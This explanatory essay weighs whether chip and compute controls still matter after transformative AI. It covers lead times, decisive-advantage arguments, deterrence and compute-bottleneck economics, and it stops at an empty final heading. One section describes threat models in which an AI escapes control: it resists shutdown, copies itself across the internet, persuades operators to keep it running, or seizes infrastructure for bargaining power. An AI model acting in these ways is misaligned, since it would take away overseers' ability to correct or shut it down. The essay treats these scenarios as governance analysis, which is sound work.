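# Whether Compute Governance Still Matters After Transformative AI Arrives

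## Compute governance and the assumed deadline

Compute governance is the practice of steering artificial intelligence (AI) by tracking, allocating or restricting the computing power, or "compute", that it needs. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips running by the thousand in data centres. Governments already govern it in some ways. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Researchers and legislators have proposed going further, with chips that report their location or stop working when a licence expires.

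People who propose compute controls often assume that the controls will be useless unless they are in place before transformative AI exists. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Some of the proposed controls would take most of a decade to build and spread, and many forecasters expect transformative AI sooner than that. If the assumption holds, much of the work on compute governance is already wasted.

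### How AI uses chips

Very few firms can make high-end AI chips for data centres. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and TSMC depends on equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). As of 2023, these chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a rule can target them without affecting the chips in phones and washing machines.

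Operators wire the finished chips together into clusters, and a developer of the most advanced models may use more than 100,000 chips. Some developers own their data centres, while others rent computing time from cloud companies. Resellers handle part of the trade, which can make chips hard to trace. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

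AI uses chips for training and inference. Training produces a model. Over weeks or months, a cluster of chips adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model. Rules about training come too late for a model that already exists, because anyone who obtains its weights can copy them like any other file. But every copy still needs chips to run, and someone with a hundred chips can run far fewer copies than someone with a hundred thousand.

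Four properties make compute easier to govern than software, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to supply them, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Computing power is quantifiable, so regulators can set a threshold and inspectors can check it. The supply chain is concentrated, so governments have only a handful of firms to deal with. All four are matters of degree. Detection, for example, is harder when chips are scattered across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, an arrangement start-ups have already used to train modest models.

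### What counts as arrival

People who say that transformative AI will "arrive" by some date may mean that a laboratory will have finished the first system capable of transforming the world, possibly without telling anyone. They may instead mean that firms, governments and individuals will be using such systems widely, or that the effects will be visible in economic output, employment or military power. Years could separate these events, so a control that comes too late for the first system may still come well before wide use.

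In December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, AI has solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and more than a billion people use it. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. Someone who dates the arrival of transformative AI by the first capable system can reasonably argue that it is happening now or has already happened inside a laboratory, while someone who dates it by change on the scale of industrialisation can look at the same facts and conclude that it is years away. They disagree partly about what "arrival" means, and partly about how quickly skill at mathematics and programming will turn into skill at everything else and how quickly institutions will adopt it.

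### The deadline as an argument

Few people spell out the reasoning behind the deadline, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The purpose of compute controls is to shape who builds the first transformative system, and how.
2. Once that system exists, control over chips has no important work left to do.
3. A given control will not be ready before the system exists.
4. So that control is useless.

Judging whether a control will be ready before transformative AI arrives means forecasting engineering and politics, and the answer differs for each control. The claim that controlling chips will no longer matter after that point is much bolder. Some people believe it because they expect whoever has the first transformative system to dominate everyone else from then on. Others expect the weights to leak or the methods to spread until access to chips no longer limits anyone.

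The dispute over the Chip Security Act illustrates this assumption. The bill, now before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to carry some safeguard against smuggling. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no expertise in law, complained that some of the bill's time limits were "longer than my AI timelines". The bill allows a year for basic safeguards, which would mean December 2027, and Rehman was not sure that humanity would survive until then. The same post urges the government to record where every exported chip is, because such records could later help to verify a treaty. This use for chip controls would not obviously end when the first powerful system appears.

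In 2025 the policy researcher David Manheim made a more general argument about the deadline. If timelines are short, he argued, chip policy comes too late, because new factories and power plants change who has computing power over a decade and would make no difference before 2028. If timelines are long, control of chip production matters little because chips go wherever they earn the most, AI spreads through trade and cloud services, and the gains go to whoever uses AI best.

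Erich Grunewald, who has studied chip smuggling, replied that this lumped together controls that take effect at very different speeds. A buyer needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to procure and install AI chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them. A restriction on finished chips should therefore affect the buyer's models after one to two and a half years, and Grunewald expected a change made in 2025 to affect Chinese models in 2027. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment take longer because they first have to slow the chip factories, and he expected a 2025 change to those restrictions to affect AI models around 2030. Controls on memory chips and design software would fall in between.

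These are one specialist's estimates, but the slower one has some historical support. China lost access to the most advanced lithography machines in 2019, and Grunewald judged that the effect on its chip output was apparent by 2023. Manheim accepted the dates and conceded that export controls on chips probably did matter, though he still thought policy on where to build chip factories came too late. He also maintained that equipment controls would not help anyone who expects transformative AI in 2029 or 2030 if they only started to have an effect in 2030. That is correct if such controls serve no purpose after transformative AI arrives, but Grunewald thought export controls could affect access to compute well into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

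### Lead times, instrument by instrument

Grunewald's point applies to more than export controls. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by engineering readiness and rated several as deployable today: export controls, physical inspections, coarse monitoring of a site's electricity use, and the ability of cloud companies to suspend a customer. None of these needs a new chip, so the remaining delay is the time it takes to pass a rule, hire staff or get permission to enter a building, which the ratings don't estimate.

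Governments can tighten chip controls quickly. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in its chip controls (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). An agency can put this type of rule into force before it has finished taking comments. In early December congressional leaders cleared three chip-export bills to join the annual defence bill, and one of them would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). New controls can also require few extra staff. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the export-control agency would need ten more full-time employees to handle the added work.

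These instruments are fast, but each has limits. A suspended cloud customer can move to a provider in another country, and a company with its own data centre has no provider to suspend it. Inspectors cannot visit every site, and the case of the Malaysian smuggler shows that they can miss violations at the sites they do visit. Cutting the power stops every chip in a building within moments, but only someone with authority over the site, or the means to take it, can do this. It also stops any other software running there, such as a hospital's, along with the training run.

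Features built into the chip promise more precision. Researchers call them hardware-enabled mechanisms, and three kinds come up most often:

- **Attestation.** A protected part of the chip measures what the chip has been doing and signs the result with a secret key. An outsider can check the signature and so trust the figure, without seeing the model or the data.
- **Location reports.** A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers together narrow the area.
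- **Usage limits.** The chip needs a licence that covers a fixed amount of computation. When it has used up that amount, it slows down or stops until the issuer renews the licence.

O'Gara and colleagues note that some mechanisms may need only software or firmware updates (firmware is the low-level code that runs a device), without new chips, because current chips already contain suitable security features. Location reporting is the clearest case. Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. The chip industry's trade association has called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia staff had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite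 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and the company did not comment.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Chip Security Act offered for the defence bill, would require a safeguard on exported chips within one year. It would not direct the government to demand physical changes to the hardware for location checks, and it would accept on-site audits or sworn statements as alternatives. Stronger safeguards could follow up to about four years after enactment. The text would not direct officials to require a kill switch, and it does not cover chips inside the United States.

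Usage limits that can withstand a determined owner will take longer to deploy. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a firmware off-switch is the fastest version to deploy, but an attacker with the chip in a laboratory might defeat it at a single weak point. The more secure design puts thousands of small security blocks into each chip, which requires a new generation of chips. Existing attestation is also too limited. According to Ansari, the protected mode on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, covers one chip at a time, while a large training run uses thousands.

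CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a hardened version of these features. Ansari adds four years for enough of the new chips to spread, since the chips already in data centres would lack the feature. The total is five and a half to eight years, so a programme that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* starts from the CNAS figures and subtracts about a year for recent progress on tamper-resistant designs, but says the right correction is unclear.

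Assuming a government that has already decided to act, the rough lead times look like this:

| Instrument | New chips? | Rough lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to a data centre | No | Hours | Order of magnitude, given authority over the site |
| Suspending a cloud customer | No | Days; months for a general rule | Order of magnitude; providers already do it |
| Inspections | No | Months to a year | Order of magnitude; access and staffing take the time |
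| Export controls on finished chips | No | 1 to 2.5 years to affect models | Grunewald's estimate |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | No | About 5 years to affect models | Grunewald's estimate |
| Location reports by software | Probably not | About 1 year | Time limit in the text from Huizenga |
| Firmware licences | No | Short term, no firm figure | CNAS; weak against physical attack |
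| Attestation of large training runs | Yes | Next chip generation at the earliest | Ansari |
| Hardened usage limits | Yes | 5.5 to 8 years | CNAS and Ansari |

The deadline argument weakens the case for the measures at the bottom of this table. Someone who expects the first transformative system in 2028 has good reason to doubt that hardened usage limits on chips will be ready by then, but that timing gives them no reason to give up on inspections or cloud rules.

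Even for the slow features, the relevant date is when they are installed. CNAS points out that a government could install a mechanism in chips without knowing what it would be for and switch it on when a need arose. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that research on such mechanisms cannot be purely reactive, because the lead times are too long to start once the need is plain.

### Work that might remain

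If chips do have work left after the first transformative system, it probably falls under four headings.

Limiting proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from reaching more actors. Even after one developer has the capability, another would need chips to train its own model or to run stolen weights at any substantial scale.

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep their promises, for example not to train a model above an agreed size. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would rely on most, such as on-chip metering and proof of how a model was trained, are also the least mature.

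Governing large-scale use means setting conditions on who runs powerful models, how many they run and for what purpose. These conditions apply to inference, which most existing proposals neglect. Ansari found no comprehensive framework in the literature for governing it.

The last use of compute governance is to slow AI-driven research, in which AI systems do much or most of the work of improving AI. Both these systems and their experiments run on chips, so limiting compute might slow the research.

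Each of these jobs has its own time limits, separate from the arrival of transformative AI. Better methods keep reducing the computing power a given capability requires, so a control aimed at one capability has to cover more and weaker chips every year to remain effective. Chipmaking may also become less concentrated. China is investing heavily in its own industry, and once a second supply chain can produce competitive chips, the firms and governments that control the first can no longer require a feature in every competitive chip. Ansari judges that the time needed to develop and spread the hardest mechanisms is of the same order as the time that concentration will last.

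## The argument that the first systems settle who is in control

The boldest premise of the deadline argument is that control over chips serves no important purpose once the first transformative system exists. People give four reasons for this. Some expect the developer of that system to dominate everyone else, and some expect the system itself to escape human control. Others think a dangerous model cannot be contained once it has been trained, or that advanced AI will take over governing and make today's tools obsolete. These arguments need separate answers, and the first two are incompatible, since a developer cannot rule the world through a system it has lost control of.

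### A lead that turns into dominance

The best-known argument that the first developer could become dominant is in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argues that this developer could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises the reasoning. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI progress accelerates, a rival who starts just behind could be far less capable by the time the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

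Suppose that a rival is always two months behind the leader and that capability, on some scale, doubles every eight months. The leader is then always about 1.2 times as capable as the rival. Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that the first three take eight, four and two months. At the end of those 14 months the leader is twice as capable as the rival, and less than two months later it is about nine times as capable. The ratio is now roughly 1 + L/r, where L is the rival's lag and r is the time left before growth would become infinite. No real process reaches that point, so the size of the lead depends on how long progress keeps accelerating before a shortage of something, possibly chips, slows it down.

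*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research organisation Forethought, describes what might happen after one project becomes the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best people across intellectual work. The project would choose what its systems obey, and the obvious choice would be to give its own board the final say. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. Forethought calls this speculative. How likely it is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much the project can do without outside suppliers.

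In steps, the argument is:

1. The first developer to automate AI research pulls ahead faster than rivals can follow.
2. It turns that lead into economic and military dominance before anyone catches up or stops it.
3. From then on it decides who may build what, so controls on chips no longer affect who holds power.

The strongest version of step 1 is the "dominance doctrine" described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which holds that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) doubts this. Suppose AI capability comes in numbered levels. The doctrine seems to assume that, at some level, AI can defeat any AI one level below it, but perhaps AI at level 30 could overpower AI at level 15 and not AI at level 29. The leader would then need a large lead, which is hard to keep because rivals can train their own models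 on the outputs of the leader's model or steal its weights. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level withstands the highest-priority operations of a capable state.

Even some believers in a decisive advantage worry about theft. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage", but he warns that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories become much more secure. The record up to 2025 gives little support to the idea of a decisive advantage. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, but this did not produce a lasting gap in capability. However, people still did most of the research in that period. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum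 accept that AI which keeps finding better algorithms could quickly open a large lead, and that AI might also help laboratories guard their model weights.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected more broadly in a guest passage of Grace's guide that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, and by the same arithmetic, a project with that budget would need about a 100-fold jump. No single project had all that money, but the required jump is much less far-fetched than it was in 2014.

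Step 2, turning capability into power, depends partly on physical production. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought advances in AI were unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. Military strength may still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has progressed slowly. Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and compare people who speculate about this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Nobody can test this in advance, which is a reason to give step 2 some weight but not to plan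 as if it were certain.

Step 3 is the weakest. Forethought itself lists ways in which other countries could restrain a government that built AGI first, and one of them is to withhold essential components for making chips until the leader shares its model. That is a compute control that would be used after the first AGI exists. The leader could benefit from chip controls too. If a rival steals the weights, the leader's remaining advantage is that it can run far more copies, and that lasts only while the rival is short of chips. Chip controls can therefore help to extend or end a lead, unless the leader is so far ahead that no rival could matter however many chips it had.

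### Rivals who threaten sabotage

A state that expects to lose everything if a rival builds superintelligence first may act before the race is over. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that great powers would forcibly stop a rival from racing to superintelligence. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state knows that a bid for dominance would bring covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on its data centres. If the threat works, no state gets far enough ahead to dominate the others. Delaney examines the proposal and the criticisms of it in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*.

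Deterrence of this sort is hard to establish. States must agree, at least tacitly, on red lines they can monitor, and they must be able and willing to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that AI projects must be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists, yet vulnerable enough to espionage and sabotage that rival states can see their progress and interrupt it.

Red lines are also hard to write. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed researchers about thresholds for AI that does AI research. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with a runaway process. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but nobody knows quite how to measure it.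 *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies a related assumption, that progress must include a stage that outsiders can both notice and interrupt in time.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack becomes more likely if one side's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* expects security officials to understand the stakes, and points out that a process that might be uncontrollable would alarm even a country's allies. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends heavily on how visible the process is, which depends partly on chips.

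Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to slow AI but not stop it permanently, because methods keep improving and developers may eventually no longer need large data centres to go beyond today's best models. They also fear escalation. Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also warns of escalation and recommends mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats.

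Both approaches need information about chips. A state that threatens a data centre has to know where it is and roughly what runs there, and a state that relies on restraint has to know that its rival is exercising it. Without this information, governments would act on guesses about each other's progress, and a wrong guess could start a war. They would need it for as long as neither side had won, including after the first AGI. Some strategists already plan for that world. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, and to preserve its leaders' options in a world with advanced AI.

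### A system that escapes its makers

The argument from loss of control needs no human winner:

1. Someone builds a system far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs.
2. The system foresees attempts to stop it and defeats them.
3. After that, no human institution can enforce a rule about chips, or about anything else.

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply switch off a superintelligent system. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, because it can do little to achieve that goal while switched off. A superintelligent system could copy itself across the internet, persuade its operators to leave it on, or break into critical infrastructure to gain bargaining power. It might also offer its code to a weak government and promise it world domination. The researchers think people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent.

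In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Peter Barnett (2026) considers a somewhat less powerful version, an AI that can acquire computing resources, copy its weights to new servers and adapt when somebody tries to shut it down. Some such systems might spread widely and do little harm, but a dangerous one could be extremely hard to remove. Barnett mentions a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and warns that even these might fail because some data centres have shielding.

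If steps 1 and 2 are both entirely true, step 3 follows, and compute governance ends along with all other governance. The likelihood of step 1 is disputed. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more. In a review the same year, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

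Still, the argument supports the deadline only if the first transformative system is also the one that escapes control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that catastrophic risks from AI could materialise long after AGI. If the first system turns out to be controllable, something could still go wrong with each successor, and training each one requires chips.

Step 2 also covers a wide range of abilities, and a system that can hack a server may not be able to defend a power station. Until a runaway system controls its own supply of hardware, its copies have to run on chips that somebody else owns, powers and could switch off. If authorities knew where the chips were and who was renting them, they would have a better chance of finding the copies. That knowledge would not help against a system as powerful as the one Rendall and colleagues describe, but it might help against the weaker systems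 that probably come first.

### A dangerous model that nobody can recall

Barnett's main concern is containment, and the paper makes the most detailed case for acting before dangerous models exist. It calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. This definition is deliberately broad, so that it includes a model that is harmless in conversation but good enough at AI research to produce a dangerous successor.

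The argument runs as follows:

1. Training such a model takes very many chips, but running it takes only a few.
2. Once the model exists, nobody can prove that every copy is gone.
3. Containing it therefore means watching every small cluster that could run it.
4. No government or group of governments can do that.

For step 1, Barnett says that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips. A regime that only has to prevent training can therefore concentrate on big data centres. In the regime Barnett outlines, governments would ban training above a set amount of computation, gather all sizeable clusters into monitored sites, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and let other states check all this. People could keep using existing models freely, because those are assumed to be safe.

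A single dangerous model would be enough to undermine this arrangement. The weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training produces many copies, since developers spread the weights over many chips and save checkpoints. Even a tamper-proof log of the whole process would not prove that no other copies exist, because someone with access to the hardware might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips. This would be easier for the developer than for any outsider. So a state that had deleted a model might be unable to convince its rivals that it had, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

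Barnett thinks the existence of such a model should lead, at the very least, to monitoring of its developer's inference and surveillance for leaks. If the weights had already leaked, inspectors would have to reach clusters that were too small to be covered by the original regime.

Barnett places this danger among 15 pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is:

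| Reversibility | Pathways in Barnett's paper |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and heavier use of inference to raise capability; development of a dangerous model; release of a dangerous model; release of an autonomous model |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small clusters; failure of restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
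| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but they form an informative pattern, with political failures mostly in the bottom row and facts about software mostly in the top one. The pathways can also lead to one another. Barnett judges that eight of the other 14 could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model.

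Better algorithms and new paradigms can weaken controls both before and after a dangerous model exists. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. At the high end, it would need only one within three years. Restraint on training would fail gradually in the first case and almost at once in the second, and Barnett says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

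Barnett does not accept step 4 outright, but says that containing a dangerous model "may prove prohibitively difficult" and that never training it would be far cheaper. This is a claim about cost. A control that costs more than governments will pay could still make a great difference if applied, so it is not irrelevant. What governments will pay can also change. Few governments would inspect every small cluster in peacetime, but they might try after an attack with an AI-designed weapon. Barnett also says that a dangerous model makes it necessary to monitor more chips.

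Whether compute governance can work also depends on its goal. Barnett wants high assurance that nobody anywhere is running the model, and a single hidden cluster defeats that. Other goals can still be met after a leak. The few chips in step 1 support only a limited amount of work at a time, which may be enough for someone who needs one good answer, such as a recipe for a pathogen, but not for someone who needs many copies of the model to automate a research laboratory or direct an army of drones. Barnett similarly allows that if a model is dangerous only when it runs for a long time on a problem, and this takes a lot of computing power, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

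So the containment argument is strong against a plan to keep every copy of a dangerous model switched off, but much weaker against efforts to limit how many copies run or to delay the next, more dangerous model.

### Leaving the problem to better AI

The last argument for the deadline is optimistic:

1. Advanced AI that does what people want will be much better than people at designing and running rules, defences and inspections.
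2. The problems that chip controls address can wait until it is available.
3. Whoever controls it will use it to solve them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept that it often makes sense to leave problems for later. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, there is limited value in paying people to search for drug candidates by hand now. The same could be true of some work on chips, such as designing tamper-proof seals, because an AI engineer might produce a better seal in a week than a human team could in five years.

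But MacAskill and Moorhouse also give reasons why some problems can't be left for better AI to solve. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country before better AI was available to stop them, and the better AI would then belong to them. Treaties and institutions also take years to negotiate, and AI might not speed this up much.

However quickly AI designs a hardened usage limit, chips containing it still have to come into wide use, which accounts for about four years of the lead time given earlier. Robots might eventually shorten that. Missing records would be harder to make up for. If nobody records where this year's chips go, a later system can't look that up, and smuggled chips leave few traces from which to reconstruct it. The argument is therefore stronger against elaborate mechanisms than against a simple register of chips.

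Step 3 has a further difficulty, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call the veil of ignorance. Today neither the United States nor China knows which will win a race to superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having it all, so both have a reason to promise now that the winner will share. After the race, the winner has no such reason. The promise is worth little unless the other side can check and enforce it. Control over chips or chipmaking equipment might make both possible, but the parties would have to arrange it before either had won.

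### Who would hold the controls

If chip controls still work after the first transformative system arrives, whoever won the race to build it may be in charge of them. A government that can refuse chips to rivals, or switch off chips abroad, could use this power to stop terrorists or to make a temporary lead permanent. Chip controls could also give companies power over who can use AI. Barnett recommends selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead, because large data centres are easier to monitor. Those buyers would then need permission from a few cloud companies, and from the governments with authority over them, to keep using AI.

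Recommendations conflict on how concentrated the chip supply chain should be. Barnett wants to keep it concentrated, since fewer factories are easier to track. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and essential parts of the supply chain distributed across democratic countries, so that nobody can gain extreme power through them. The choice matters because, by Forethought's reasoning, a consortium that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to restrain than a single country, as nobody outside would have components to withhold.

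The conflict is partly about two different things, the number of sites to watch and the number of parties who must agree. A supply chain can have few factories and still need the consent of several governments, as today's roughly does, although the United States has more influence over it than Taiwan or the Netherlands. An off switch built into the chips could likewise require keys from several countries. This would make both abuse and rapid response harder, and the vetoes would offer no protection if all the countries holding them wanted the same thing.

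Forethought suggests other safeguards for a joint AGI project that might also suit a chip authority. It favours a coalition of democracies with fixed voting weights, under an interim agreement that expires and must then be renegotiated. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to steal the model or attack the project. Forethought holds these views only weakly, and excluding non-democracies is a weakness for chip controls because China is unlikely to submit its data centres to an authority in which it has no vote.

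Entrenchment is a danger because chip controls might keep working while the wrong people are using them, so none of this supports the claim that the controls stop mattering. That danger is a reason to decide who may use the strongest controls before building them.

### Premises that evidence can test

Several of the premises above are factual claims about research, hardware or the spread of technology, and evidence could strengthen or weaken them well before anyone builds a superintelligence:

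| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A small lead in AI-driven research keeps growing | Research slows when computing power runs short, or rivals keep catching up within months |
| Stolen weights or copied methods make a rival equal | Rivals with the same model achieve much less because they have fewer chips |
| A few chips are enough to do serious harm | The worst harms need large numbers of copies or long running times |
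| Nobody can watch enough of the world's chips | Most computing power stays in large sites, and monitoring withstands attempts to cheat |
| Controls can wait for better AI | New mechanisms still take years to reach the chips in use, whoever designs them |

Other premises cannot yet be tested, such as whether a superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent or let anyone switch it off. Some of the disagreement is also about values. People who want near-certainty that no dangerous model ever runs will consider an imperfect control a failure, while people who hope to gain five years, or to keep a thousand copies of a model from becoming a million, may think it well worth having.

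## Economic models: whether limiting compute slows research done by AI

Whether a small lead in AI-driven research keeps growing depends partly on how much the research can speed up without more chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of people.

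But researchers also have to test their ideas, and AI experiments run on chips. If millions of AI systems doing research spend most of their time waiting to run experiments, limits on chips could hold back AI progress long after the first transformative system exists. Those limits will barely slow the research if the systems can replace most experiments with careful thought.

### Labour and experiments

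Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much research effort a set of inputs produces. For AI research, the two main inputs are cognitive labour and experimental compute. Cognitive labour means thinking up ideas, writing code and interpreting results, whether people or AI systems do it. Experimental compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas, rather than to train the final model or serve customers.

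The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that wants the same amount of research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ%. Most of the literature uses a formula in which σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

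F is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is cognitive labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ). When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one makes the other much less useful. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. Doubling both inputs doubles F at any σ, a property called constant returns to scale.

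Suppose that the two inputs have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and both start at 1, so that F is also 1. Automation then raises labour 100-fold while experimental compute stays the same. After that, a new rule halves either the experimental compute or all of the developer's chips:

| σ | Effort after labour rises 100-fold | If experimental compute then halves | If all chips halve instead |
|---|---|---|---|
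| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 (down 50%) | 1.0 (down 50%) |
| 1 | 10 | 7.1 (down 29%) | 5 (down 50%) |
| 2 | 30 | 29 (down 5%) | 15 (down 50%) |

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and F is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98. Almost all the extra labour is wasted, and even infinite labour could only raise F to 2. Experiments limit the research, so halving them roughly halves it. At σ = 2, the extra labour is very productive, and losing half the experiments barely slows the research.

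The last column is the same at every σ because AI researchers run on chips. A limit on all of a developer's chips therefore cuts both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, and with constant returns, halving both inputs halves the research effort. Moving chips from one use to the other wouldn't help if the developer had already divided them well. Human staff would reduce the effect of the limit, but only slightly if AI does nearly all the work. Export controls, which restrict chips for any purpose, can therefore be effective at any σ, while a rule that restricts only experiments needs a low σ.

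The formula is less plausible at extremes. At σ = 2, a laboratory with no experimental compute would still produce 25 times its original effort, even though it could not test anything. The true σ probably changes with the mix of inputs, falling as experiments become scarce.

Small differences in σ matter a great deal when it is below 1. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates the greatest speed-up that unlimited AI labour could bring if experimental compute stayed at its current level and the inputs had equal weight. It is about 6-fold at ρ = −0.4 (σ of about 0.7) and about 30-fold at ρ = −0.2 (σ of about 0.8). A 6-fold speed-up would fit a year of progress into two months, and a 30-fold one would fit it into about 12 days. Both cases count as bottlenecks in the economic sense, since progress cannot accelerate for ever, but they would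 leave governments in very different positions.

The 0.7 comes from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing, so it is weak evidence about AI laboratories. A commenter on the post pointed out that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either one becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this a persuasive objection to the simple formula, but a less persuasive one to a version in which researchers need experiments at nearly the scale of the biggest models.

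### Evidence from four developers

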